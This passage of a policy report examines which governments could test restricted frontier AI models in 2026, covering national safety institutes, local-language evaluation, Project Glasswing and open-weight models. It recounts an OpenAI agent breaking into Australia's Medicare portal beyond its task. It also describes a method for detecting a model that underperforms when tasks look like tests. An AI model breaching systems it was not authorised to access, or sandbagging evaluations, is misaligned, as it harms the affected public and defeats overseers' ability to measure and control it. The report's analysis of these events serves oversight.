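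The Center for American Progress calls the arrangement licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June, when OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. "Licensing" is a fair description of what happened to Mythos 5, which American institutions could use while foreign ones could not. The term is too strong as a legal description, though, because developers have no published duty to apply and no formal right to an answer.

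### The American case

The administration's main argument is security. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps whoever has it first, and the senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received new models. A short delay for foreign testers gives American agencies time to fix the flaws the model finds. It also reduces the number of people who could leak or misuse the model. Chatham House lists anxiety about China's access to advanced AI among the motives behind American policy.

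The security argument is weaker when the same software runs everywhere. On 22 October governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. A government that learns of such a flaw late is exposed for longer, and attacks on its systems can affect American companies that do business there. The security argument also supports delaying access better than denying it. When more than 100 American companies and institutions had Mythos 5, giving it to one more government testing body would have added little to the number of places it could leak from, although the United States can punish a leak more easily at home.

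Misuse was apparently the reason for the June order, but Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported that security experts had asked the Commerce Department in an open letter to lift the controls. They accepted that Mythos-class models could find flaws and write working attacks, but pointed out that other models could too. The controls would therefore do little to stop attackers, while taking a useful tool away from defenders. Excluding foreign institutes also removes their help in finding jailbreaks before launch.

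The senior official's other reason was that "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier ...". A state has a reasonable claim to examine its own companies' products first. It is less clear that this had been the policy for every model. AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, before the executive order, and helped to test Fable 5 before its launch in June. The American government may have finished its tests first in both cases, but no public account shows that it did.

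### What allies objected to

Critics in Europe first objected to the power of the developers. In April the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Politico he was deeply concerned that companies, rather than regulators, were deciding how to handle the risks of Mythos. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, raised a similar worry about private control. By July the criticism had turned to Washington, with Chatham House arguing that its changes of policy confused markets and allies, and that keeping models from foreign institutes would weaken the evidence and trust that governments need in a shared crisis. Public rules are one answer to both complaints. RUSI contrasts the classified American threshold with the EU's powers to examine models, which are published in the AI Act.

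Officials were more careful in public. The Commission described its contact with Anthropic as "constructive engagement" even when it had obtained only the older model, and Narayan stressed Britain's trust in the United States. Such mild statements are poor evidence of how worried governments were, because those that depend on American goodwill have good reason to avoid a public quarrel. Experts and other citizens in Australia were more direct. The day after the June order, their *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026) asked the Australian government to respond to the order, but it does not show what that government thought.

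At the G7 summit in June, some leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme as a more stable arrangement for access to advanced AI, but RUSI reports that the meeting produced nothing conclusive. Chatham House expects such a scheme to increase fears of a gap between the countries inside it and the rest.

### Countries outside the closest alliances

The table lists the non-American public bodies that official statements and press reports name as having special access to particular models.

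| Model | Public bodies outside the United States |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI (April) |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | AISI (before launch), ENISA (Mythos 5, September) |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | ENISA |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI, ENISA |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | None as of September |
| Gemini 4 Argon | AISI (October) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI (before release) |

Every body in the table is British or belongs to the EU. India and Japan have safety institutes, but The Star described AISI as the only body outside the United States that had received Mythos Preview for safety testing. None of the reports and statements behind the table mentions a request from India, Japan, Brazil or Kenya for access to a restricted model, or a developer's reply to one. Their institutes or ministries may have asked privately or obtained models without any announcement. The evidence is firmer for Mythos 5.1, because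 the statement that no organisation outside the United States had it covers all four countries.

Under the June order, governments, companies and universities in these countries also lost access to Fable 5, at the same time as the British and the Australians. They got it back on 1 July if Anthropic served their country, and could then test the public version, with its safeguards. They were in the same position as most of Europe in April, but without the EU's market to strengthen a request for more access.

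Hosting data centres may do little to help a government get access to the most capable models. The United Arab Emirates has a campus planned in Abu Dhabi, and its residents could buy Fable 5.1 when it came out in September. But Mythos 5.1 was only for American organisations, and the Emirati government had no announced access to it. The UK, which has no comparable campus, was in the same position that month, but by October it had regained access to other new models. Its advantages were a testing body that developers already knew and a government that could raise the matter with Washington.

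## Which countries have safety institutes, and is compute what the others lack?

Nine countries and the European Union belong to an international network of public bodies that test AI models. The British institute has about 200 staff, while the South Korean one has only six people doing technical evaluations. These differences in staffing do not match differences in compute. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, but its testing centre is much smaller than the UK's.

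### The network and its members

Governments founded the network in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to a UK government press release. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

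The network works mainly on methods. At a meeting in Seoul in 2026, the members presented their first guide to good practice, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting a model's best performance. Some institutes also published their own papers. Singapore's discusses how to test a whole AI system instead of the model alone, and Canada's discusses what evaluators should disclose. The French institute, INESIA, wrote for evaluators with few resources. Its paper advises them to establish which decision a test will inform, then run a light test and do more thorough testing only if the first finds something. The members also have national interests to promote. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said that its testing centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

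Kenya is the network's only member from the Global South, as the country's special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, pointed out at a February 2026 event (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026). Membership gives Kenya a say in the common methods, but it has no documented role in running the models in the network's joint tests.

India, Brazil and China are outside the network. *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, a study from the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, covers existing and planned institutes in all three. It warns that new institutes in the Global South may struggle to find money and specialists, and cannot simply copy those of richer countries. India already has an institute, but Abhishek Singh of the government's IndiaAI Mission said at the February event that the country's expertise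 was limited and held in a few research institutions.

The table compares six of the public bodies. Its last column shows whether official statements or press reports in 2026 named the body as having access to frontier models beyond what ordinary customers get.

| Public body | Size | Special access reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute (AISI) | About 200 staff; £66 million in 2025–26 | Yes, often before release |
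| US: CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | 34 evaluation staff; $10 million a year | Yes |
| EU: AI Office | 36 people in its evaluation unit | Yes, but for the cybersecurity agency ENISA |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | 31 staff; ¥380 million in a supplementary budget | No |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Six technical evaluators | No |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | No |

These figures do not all count the same thing. The American and Korean staff numbers come from a Korean news report, 이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026), which gives 200 for the UK. But Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) counted only 90 experts among the roughly 200 people at the British institute in September 2025. Britain therefore probably had about 15 times as many technical staff as Korea, not 33 times. Japan's 31 include people who also work for other public bodies.

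The budgets are also hard to compare. Britain's science ministry, DSIT, plans £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30, not counting the extra £120 million that the government announced in October. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, while IFP had found an operating budget of $15 million. Both figures are less than a fifth of the British one. Japan's ¥380 million is £1.9 million at the Cabinet Office's rate of 200 yen to the pound, but it comes from a supplementary budget and may not be the institute's only money. The Australian figure is the least reliable because it comes from Longterm Wiki's *Australian AI Safety Institute*, which says the institute began work in early 2026.

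### Does testing follow compute?

A country can build a strong safety institute without a large share of the world's chips, as the UK has done. The UK has only a small share of the world's AI compute and produces few notable models. Yet Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, calls the UK's AISI the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models, and AISI's published tests include some of the most demanding cyber exercises. The UK does have one leading developer, Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company.

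The UK government has promised AISI dedicated access to public computing in a policy paper, and developers have let it test their models on the developers' own machines, so the British case does not show that an institute can do without compute. AISI still depends on developers' cooperation. Anthropic, for example, did not give it Mythos 5.1.

The United States, by contrast, has plenty of chips, but its testing centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. According to AP, the centre hired a director in April 2026 and the government dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that this could lead to altered or suppressed findings, while supporters think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

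The American government may do substantial testing that it does not publish. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release results, or even say whether a company took part. Because the developers are on its territory, the government has power over their models, but this has not given it a large civilian institute whose work outsiders can check.

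South Korea produced more notable models in 2024–25 than any country except the United States and China, but its AI safety institute has six evaluators. 이데일리 reports that the institute also has much less computing equipment than its British, American and Japanese counterparts, so compute is one of the things it lacks. An institute can lack compute even when its country has plenty, because data centres do not help evaluators unless the government reserves chips for them or gives them money to rent some.

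The Japanese economy ministry's plan for strengthening the country's safety institute, 経済産業省's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), says that the institute's staff and budget are inadequate for it to do its job properly. The cost of tokens supports this diagnosis. The hypothetical 200-task evaluation, at $21,600, would use less than 1% of ¥380 million. Japan could pay for many such tests, but a staff of 31, some with other jobs, could not design and interpret many of them.

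Six bodies are too few to show how much compute matters on average, and only one of them has both a large staff and a long public record of testing frontier models. Single cases can still contradict a general rule. The UK has a strong institute without a large share of the world's chips, and a large share did not guarantee the United States a large or open one. The sample also cannot separate the effect of compute from that of wealth, because every network member except Kenya is rich.

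### People, law and political priority

The British institute's lead may be partly due to its ability to hire. It could pay above the usual government rates and, according to the Japanese comparison, recruited professors and former employees of Google and OpenAI. A country whose specialists can earn several times as much at a company or abroad will find it hard to do the same. Okolo and Raji list the emigration of researchers as one cause of the Global Majority's disadvantage. This evidence is indirect. A proper test would compare institutes' salaries with what their candidates could earn elsewhere, and track where trained evaluators go to work.

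A shortage of trained people also limits who notices problems. Amir Banifatemi, chief responsible AI officer at the technology company Cognizant, argued at the February event that the people who build safety tools have little experience of the conditions in which those tools fail. Hiring more people from the same few places would not add that experience.

Legal powers have less effect on who can test models. The EU has the strongest powers among the six but had to wait for Mythos 5, while AISI, which has no power to demand a model, usually gets new ones before release. Legal powers matter more once a test has found a problem the developer should fix. Banifatemi observed that companies face no penalty for being unsafe, so they leave safety out of their financial plans.

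Japan's current AI law only allows the state to investigate, give guidance and offer advice. 日本時事新聞 reported in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) that on 11 November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group discussed a draft that would require companies with AI above a certain level of performance to take safety measures and report to the government. Officials could then make recommendations and issue orders backed by penalties. But to decide whether a company's measures were adequate, they would need the kind of specialists Japan's safety institute lacks.

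Political priority fits the six cases better than either of these. The British government has funded AISI since 2023 and set out its budget to 2030. The October package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) included £415 million for AI security, of which £120 million was for AISI. The rest was for biosecurity, cyber defence and a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, so the UK is also funding responses to what its testers find. The American government could easily afford a budget as large as AISI's but has chosen not to provide one.

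Priorities can change quickly after a shock. Japan adopted its first AI Basic Plan in December 2025 and published a draft revision only six months later, as regulators were responding to Claude Mythos, according to Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026). The revision, which the Cabinet approved on 14 July, calls for a substantial expansion of the safety institute's abilities. Jiji Press' *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan* describes it as a response to growing cyber risk. Japan did not need new chips to make that decision, but priorities are a less convincing explanation for poor countries, which would have to find £60 million a year in much smaller budgets with more urgent claims on them.

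An agreement with a developer does not make up for a small staff. The Japanese institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025. Japan's Cabinet Office lists the main items as sharing information, developing evaluation tools and exchanging views on where AI is going, but does not mention access to unreleased models.

### Tests that depend on local knowledge

Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research organisation, and four partners launched the Global South AI Safety Research Network on 20 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit, where speakers called it the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Its members are research and civil-society organisations, whereas the members of the network that Kenya belongs to are government bodies. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, said that many countries in the Global South were unlikely to have a safety institute soon. She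 argued that civil-society groups could do some of an institute's work because they see how people use AI in clinics, schools and courts.

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from her own country, Malawi. A pregnant woman tells an AI health service that her waters have broken, so she should go to a health facility. The local expression she uses literally means "I have thrown away water." A model that takes this literally may give advice about water and miss the emergency. Sibande offered this as an illustration, not a test result, but it shows why translating an English benchmark is not enough. A translator who starts from the English phrase might never produce the words a Malawian mother would use.

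To test the model properly, a team could collect 500 descriptions of symptoms from mothers, write each in three ways, and ask midwives which ones call for a referral. The team would then give the model all 1,500 messages and count the emergencies it misses. It would also count false alarms, because women would soon stop trusting a service that sent them all to a distant clinic. At 1,000 tokens a message, the test would use 1.5 million tokens and cost about $11 at the earlier example's price of $7.20 per million. If each message takes a midwife four minutes to write and check, the test would also require 100 hours of midwives' time.

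The same test in 2,000 languages would use three billion tokens and cost $21,600, about as much as the hypothetical evaluation that Japan could easily afford. It would also take 200,000 hours of work, or about 100 people working full time for a year. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, described this as the main difficulty for her company, which would need such tests for thousands of languages and perhaps millions of cultural settings. The company would also need to repeat them after releasing each product.

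The shortage of language data makes this harder. Chenai Chair directs the African Language Hub at Masakhane, which works on AI for African languages. She said that the continent had more than 2,000 documented languages and that Masakhane was building good datasets for 50 of them. Kiswahili does have large datasets, but people in Nairobi and Mombasa speak it very differently, so a model that passes a test in the standard language could still misunderstand users in both cities.

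A service can fail even when the text of its advice is accurate. Chair described a farming service that gives women advice in a male-sounding voice. Where gender-based violence is common, this could deepen mistrust or make women's situation worse. She said something similar had happened when people set up internet services in a community without consulting it. Testers would find the problem only by talking to the women who use the service, and perhaps also to those who have stopped using it.

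Rich countries also have reasons to build local tests. In *JAI-Trust*, 村上 (2026), the director of Japan's institute, presented a project to develop safety and security benchmarks for generative AI in Japan. India has 22 official languages, and Singh said that evaluators mostly judge models on English benchmarks. He added that frontier developers had promised at the summit to share data on how people use their models and to measure performance in more languages.

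Missing language data helps explain why governments know little about some local harms. It explains much less about who can test a model's hacking ability, since that usually does not require understanding local users. Compute is still relevant. Thigo listed access to it among four gaps he wanted the new network to address. The others were a shortage of people skilled in red-teaming, poor knowledge of languages and cultures, and the power of a few institutions to decide what benchmarks measure. He also complained that researchers had to evaluate models from the outside, and more chips would not give them inside access to a closed model.

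For its first year, the network planned to build multilingual benchmarks, classify gender-related harms, write advice for governments buying AI systems, study better evaluation methods and test health information systems. The advice on buying could give countries without a safety institute some influence, since a health ministry can require a local test before it signs a contract. In May, Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* announced that the network would also produce a report on how people in the Global South build, use and maintain AI systems, and on the resulting risks.

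### Frontier risks and everyday harms

Chinasa Okolo, who co-wrote *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, thinks the mainstream safety agenda is too narrow. She told iAfrica that "Western-centric approaches" had dominated it and often excluded the experience of people in the Global South. She called for evaluation in more languages, public participation in governing AI and investment in regional infrastructure. A Brookings series on AI safety similarly aims to move beyond Western assumptions about what counts as a danger. Thigo would extend the definition to bias, misinformation and environmental damage across the whole life of an AI system.

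Part of the disagreement is about who chooses which risks institutes test for. An institute that tests only for cyberattacks and biological weapons may report that a model is acceptable even though it gives dangerous medical advice in Chichewa, a language of Malawi. The British institute strengthened this worry in 2025 when it changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". According to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, observers took the change as a sign that the institute would not work on problems such as algorithmic bias.

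Others want the Global South to take part in work on frontier risks as well. Singh accepted the account of these risks in the international scientific reports led by Yoshua Bengio, and argued that the next step was to give more countries the tools to detect and reduce them. Encode Justice (2025), a youth-led campaign group, called on richer countries to help establish safety institutes in the Global South, starting with a study of the obstacles, to be done within six months. The practical reason is that misuse of a model can harm countries that did not build it. After AI models found the PHP flaws in October, for example, a government with few security specialists would have found it harder to repair its websites.

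The two agendas are compatible in principle, and Thigo supports parts of both. He wants developers to make frontier models safer, researchers in the Global South to have the means to test them, and more attention to Kenyans who use these models for emotional support. But the agendas compete for people and money. A midwife can help test a health service but not whether a model could assist an attack on a power grid, and an institute with six evaluators cannot do much of either kind of testing. Funders may also influence which agenda an institute pursues. The University of Cape Town leads an African hub on AI safety with British and Canadian development money, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*. The hub's stated aims include training African researchers and getting African priorities into global safety frameworks.

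## What can a country without access do when AI causes harm?

A government may have to deal with damage caused by a model it has never tested. The government can do much of this work on its own computers, but some of the work requires records and controls that only the developer has. Australia faced this problem in 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a government health insurance portal and the company took 83 days to tell the government.

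The table divides the response to an AI incident into six stages. In practice they overlap, and some may happen in a different order.

| Stage | What the affected country can do itself | What depends on the developer or its home government |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: noticing that something is wrong | Monitor its networks and keep records of activity | Searching the logs of what the model did |
| Attribution: finding out who or what caused it | Trace the traffic to an internet address | Linking it to a model, a user and the instructions the model received |
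| Notification: telling those affected | Warn its own agencies and companies | Reporting incidents the country has not noticed |
| Containment: stopping further damage | Disconnect the system or block the traffic | Stopping the agent, closing the account or withdrawing the model |
| Repair: removing the weakness | Fix its own software and install updates | Correcting the model, and sharing flaws that restricted models find |
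| Redress: penalties, compensation or new rules | Investigate, change the law, fine a local subsidiary | Handing over evidence and enforcing judgments abroad |

The developer's home government matters most for attribution, because foreign police may have to ask it to obtain the developer's logs. If a criminal runs an open-weight model on private hardware, the developer has no logs to hand over or account to close.

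### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. There it found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

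Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not detect the breach. OpenAI found it by searching the records of billions of agent runs after the news that its agents had hacked the American company Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

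The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had not recorded the incident. It then waited another 29 days, from 12 August to 10 September, before telling anyone in Australia. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts first. The last nine days passed inside the Australian government. OpenAI had written to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, and staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and Australia's AI Safety Institute was among the bodies that heard only after nine days. A contact point staffed at all hours would have removed some of this delay without requiring any AI chips.

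Once the Australians had the email, specialists reproduced the flaw and began to secure the portal without using the model that had found it. They could also search the server's records for traces of the agent, if the portal had kept enough of them. But they could not learn from the portal what task the agent had been given or why it had chosen this target. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the agent had read patient records or kept a way back in. The first point is easier to check from the server than the second.

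Australia also depended on OpenAI to learn the extent of the problem. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon said the company knew of no further cases in Australia. To verify this, an official would need OpenAI's logs and a lot of compute to search them. OpenAI was using about 7,000 GPUs to review 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Thirty days at $500,000 a day comes to $15 million, which is as much as the annual operating budget that IFP found for the American government's testing centre. Compute therefore limits who can run an independent investigation of this size, but any government would first need the developer to share its logs.

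OpenAI has since started monitoring training runs in real time, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. The company was able to warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Australia benefits from this change but has no control over it.

So far, redress has consisted mainly of an apology. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear before the committee, and a parliament has little power over a witness who stays abroad. The government set up a task force and is examining whether the breach broke Australian law. It is also considering a duty to report AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Such a duty could have shortened the 29 days in which the company knew about the breach but did not disclose it. To address the 54 days before that,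 the law would also have had to require developers to monitor their agents.

Australia is a close American ally and has its own safety institute, so a country with neither could easily have fared worse. OpenAI says it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, but a prompt email would not have helped much at a ministry where nobody reads the security inbox.

### Project Glasswing

The Medicare portal had a flaw that its owners had not found. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is meant to help defenders find such flaws before attackers do, by giving selected organisations a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their own software. Anthropic launched it on 7 April with roughly 50 organisations. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation among them. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

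On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they all have software whose failure could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic has not published the list of countries. The Financial Times named 14, which the Australian trade magazine IDM repeats: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. At least two countries are missing, and one must be the United States, because the new members include American companies such as Okta. India is the only named country from the Global South, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

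Most known members are companies. Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's powerful AI*, citing the Financial Times, lists members including Samsung, the payments network Swift and the NATO alliance. The newspaper also listed ENISA, an EU agency that was still negotiating its terms. In India, the government's computer emergency team, CERT-In, was to get access along with the software companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India*. A country can therefore have members even if its government is not one.

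### What the members found, and when

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

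Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. By 22 May, it had reported 1,596 flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 97 of them (6%), according to dashboard figures copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, the dashboard showed 5,087 flaws reported and 629 patched, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). The models had flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws in total. Finding flaws has become much easier than checking and repairing them. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

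These are Anthropic's own counts. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in the May figures, objected that almost nothing had been patched, and disputed that Mythos was better at this work than other models. Anthropic has since made some checking possible. Outside security firms hired by Anthropic reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic also publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, so that readers can later verify that nobody altered the details. The security company VulnCheck identified 18 published findings that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, so some of the repairs would evidently have happened anyway.

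The first members had access at least nine weeks before the public could use a model of this class, from 7 April until Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. Some partners had started several weeks earlier. The lead was longer for security work, because Fable 5 blocks much of it. In late August, Anthropic widened defenders' access to Mythos 5 through security companies and its own products, as ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports. On 6 October, 26 weeks after 7 April, it opened its newest models to security teams that apply and pass its checks. An organisation outside the first group waited between two and six months, depending on what it needed the model for.

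Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the new rules in three tiers. The lowest tier covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software and confirming flaws. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The middle tier is for teams that carry out authorised attacks on their employers' or clients' systems, and applicants must show proof such as professional certificates or published research. The highest tier covers attack tests on critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the American government.

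Anthropic says most operators of critical infrastructure don't need the highest tier. But the hypothetical energy ministry might well need it. If it did, the United States would have a say in whether another country could use the model to test its own grid.

### Are excluded countries less safe?

A repair to shared software protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The corrected version protects a phone owner in Malawi as well as it protects one in California. Anthropic's list also includes a serious flaw in DHIS2, an open-source system that health ministries in many poorer countries use to manage their data. The ministries did not need to be members of Glasswing for this flaw to be found.

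Software that only one country uses, such as a national tax system or a land registry, is unlikely to be among the projects that Anthropic scans. In a country of ten million people, it could never meet the 100-million mark that most of the June members passed. The United States has arrangements for such local systems. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register, directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including restricted models where appropriate. Anthropic has also promised up to $15 million for the cyber defence of American state, local, tribal and territorial governments, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*.

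Exclusion from the restricted model only partly explains why local systems are weak. Anthropic says that public models can find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Kwon described the Medicare breach as "not super-sophisticated", which suggests that an ordinary security test might have found the weakness first. Australia reportedly had Glasswing members by June, but their access did not protect a portal that none of them was checking. Many governments probably need people who can test and repair local software more urgently than they need access to the restricted model.

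When a flaw is found and patched, a country that is slow to install the patch can be worse off for a while than if nobody had found the flaw, provided attackers didn't already know of it. By convention, researchers publish the details of a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. If the details come out 45 days after the patch, a country that installed it after ten days is already safe, but one that takes 120 days spends 75 days with a flaw that anyone can read about. Skilled attackers can start before publication by comparing the old code with the new to work out what changed, and models like Mythos make that faster.

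How much this harms excluded countries depends on how quickly they install patches compared with members. Anthropic's dashboard doesn't measure this because it counts the patches maintainers have released rather than those users have installed. A better test would be to scan internet-facing servers for a known flaw at regular intervals after the patch is released, and compare countries with and without Glasswing members. The comparison would have to control for income, since richer countries are more likely to have both members and staff who install updates promptly.

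The claim that Glasswing leaves excluded countries less safe is therefore strongest for local systems in the months before comparable models became available. For shared software, the members' work probably makes most countries safer eventually, and how soon depends on how quickly each country installs updates.

### Who hears about flaws and incidents

On 14 July, as the executive order required, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a new channel for reporting software flaws that AI finds. The Treasury, the Department of War and the cybersecurity agency CISA manage it, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Gold Eagle collects reports, removes duplicates and checks that the flaws are real. Reports that qualify become cases on CISA's existing disclosure platform, where the agency coordinates with those who can fix the software, as ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for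 AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) explains.

The White House's Gold Eagle initiative could save software maintainers from reading duplicate vulnerability reports by sorting them centrally. But it mainly coordinates repairs and does not order companies to make them (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said the government had promised too much, though they thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to repair first.

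The White House would not name the participants in the clearinghouse but described them as "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies" (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). The executive order does not mention foreign governments in connection with the clearinghouse either. A foreign software maker would presumably hear about a flaw in its own product, because it has to write the patch. A foreign hospital that uses the product would have to wait for the patch, while an American one might be warned earlier to take precautions.

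Gold Eagle also deals with flaws in software, not with reports of what AI agents have done. Australia would not necessarily have learned from it that an agent had been inside the Medicare portal. The incident channel between the United States and China is closer to a system for reporting what agents have done, but a third country would hear about an incident only if Washington or Beijing chose to pass the information on, even if the damage was in that country.

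The EU has a legal right to receive reports of serious incidents from the largest developers. Most other governments, including nearly all those in Africa and Latin America, must rely on public security notices and whatever a developer decides to send them. National computer emergency teams can pass on public notices, as ThaiCERT does in Thailand. To receive private warnings, a government needs at least to tell the main developers whom to contact. Australia's experience suggests that this contact should not be a single agency's public inbox.

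## Can open-weight models make up for missing access?

A government that cannot get a restricted model from its developer can download an open-weight one instead. This gives it white-box access without anyone's permission, but the model will trail the best closed ones by about three to eight months, depending on the test. Running one of the largest open-weight models privately also takes at least eight expensive chips.

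### What a tester can do with the weights

A tester who has a model's weights can read and change its internal activations, which a customer of a closed service can't do. Suppose the hypothetical energy ministry suspects that a model underperforms when a task looks like a test. Its team writes 500 tasks that look like tests and 500 that look like ordinary work, and records the model's activations on each. It then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart using only the activations. If the probe also works on new tasks, the model probably represents the difference. The team can then weaken that signal in the activations and run the attack tasks again. If the success rate rises from 10% to 25%, the first tests probably understated what the model can do. The probe may have detected something trivial, such as a difference in writing style, so the team would have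 to repeat the work with better-matched tasks.

The ministry can also fine-tune the model to remove refusals or improve safety in a local language, while keeping its grid drawings on its own machines.

Repeating a test is also easier with open weights, because they are a file that stays the same until someone alters it. The tester must still fix the software settings and the random choices the model makes as it writes, and even then different chips may round numbers slightly differently. A closed model can change or disappear between tests. Solicitors Journal (2026) reports that many AI vendors' standard terms let the vendor end the service at any time. The terms often release the vendor from its duties if a government order stops the service, but the customer usually still has to pay.

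The weights do not come with the training data, which can make results hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes the security company Irregular's tests of the publicly downloadable version of a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). The model refused none of 13 simulated attack scenarios and completed three at least once. In another test, it had to find flaws the testers had planted in open-source code. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so the score alone would have exaggerated the model's ability to find unfamiliar flaws.

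### How far behind are they?

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared models on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, it found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. This method counts a near-tie as catching up. If the open-weight model must score higher, the lag grows to six months. The average difference was eight points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

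Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. The index also leaves out models without enough public results, including some that companies have not released.

An American government test supports the first warning. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of which were not public, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model appeared only about two months behind.

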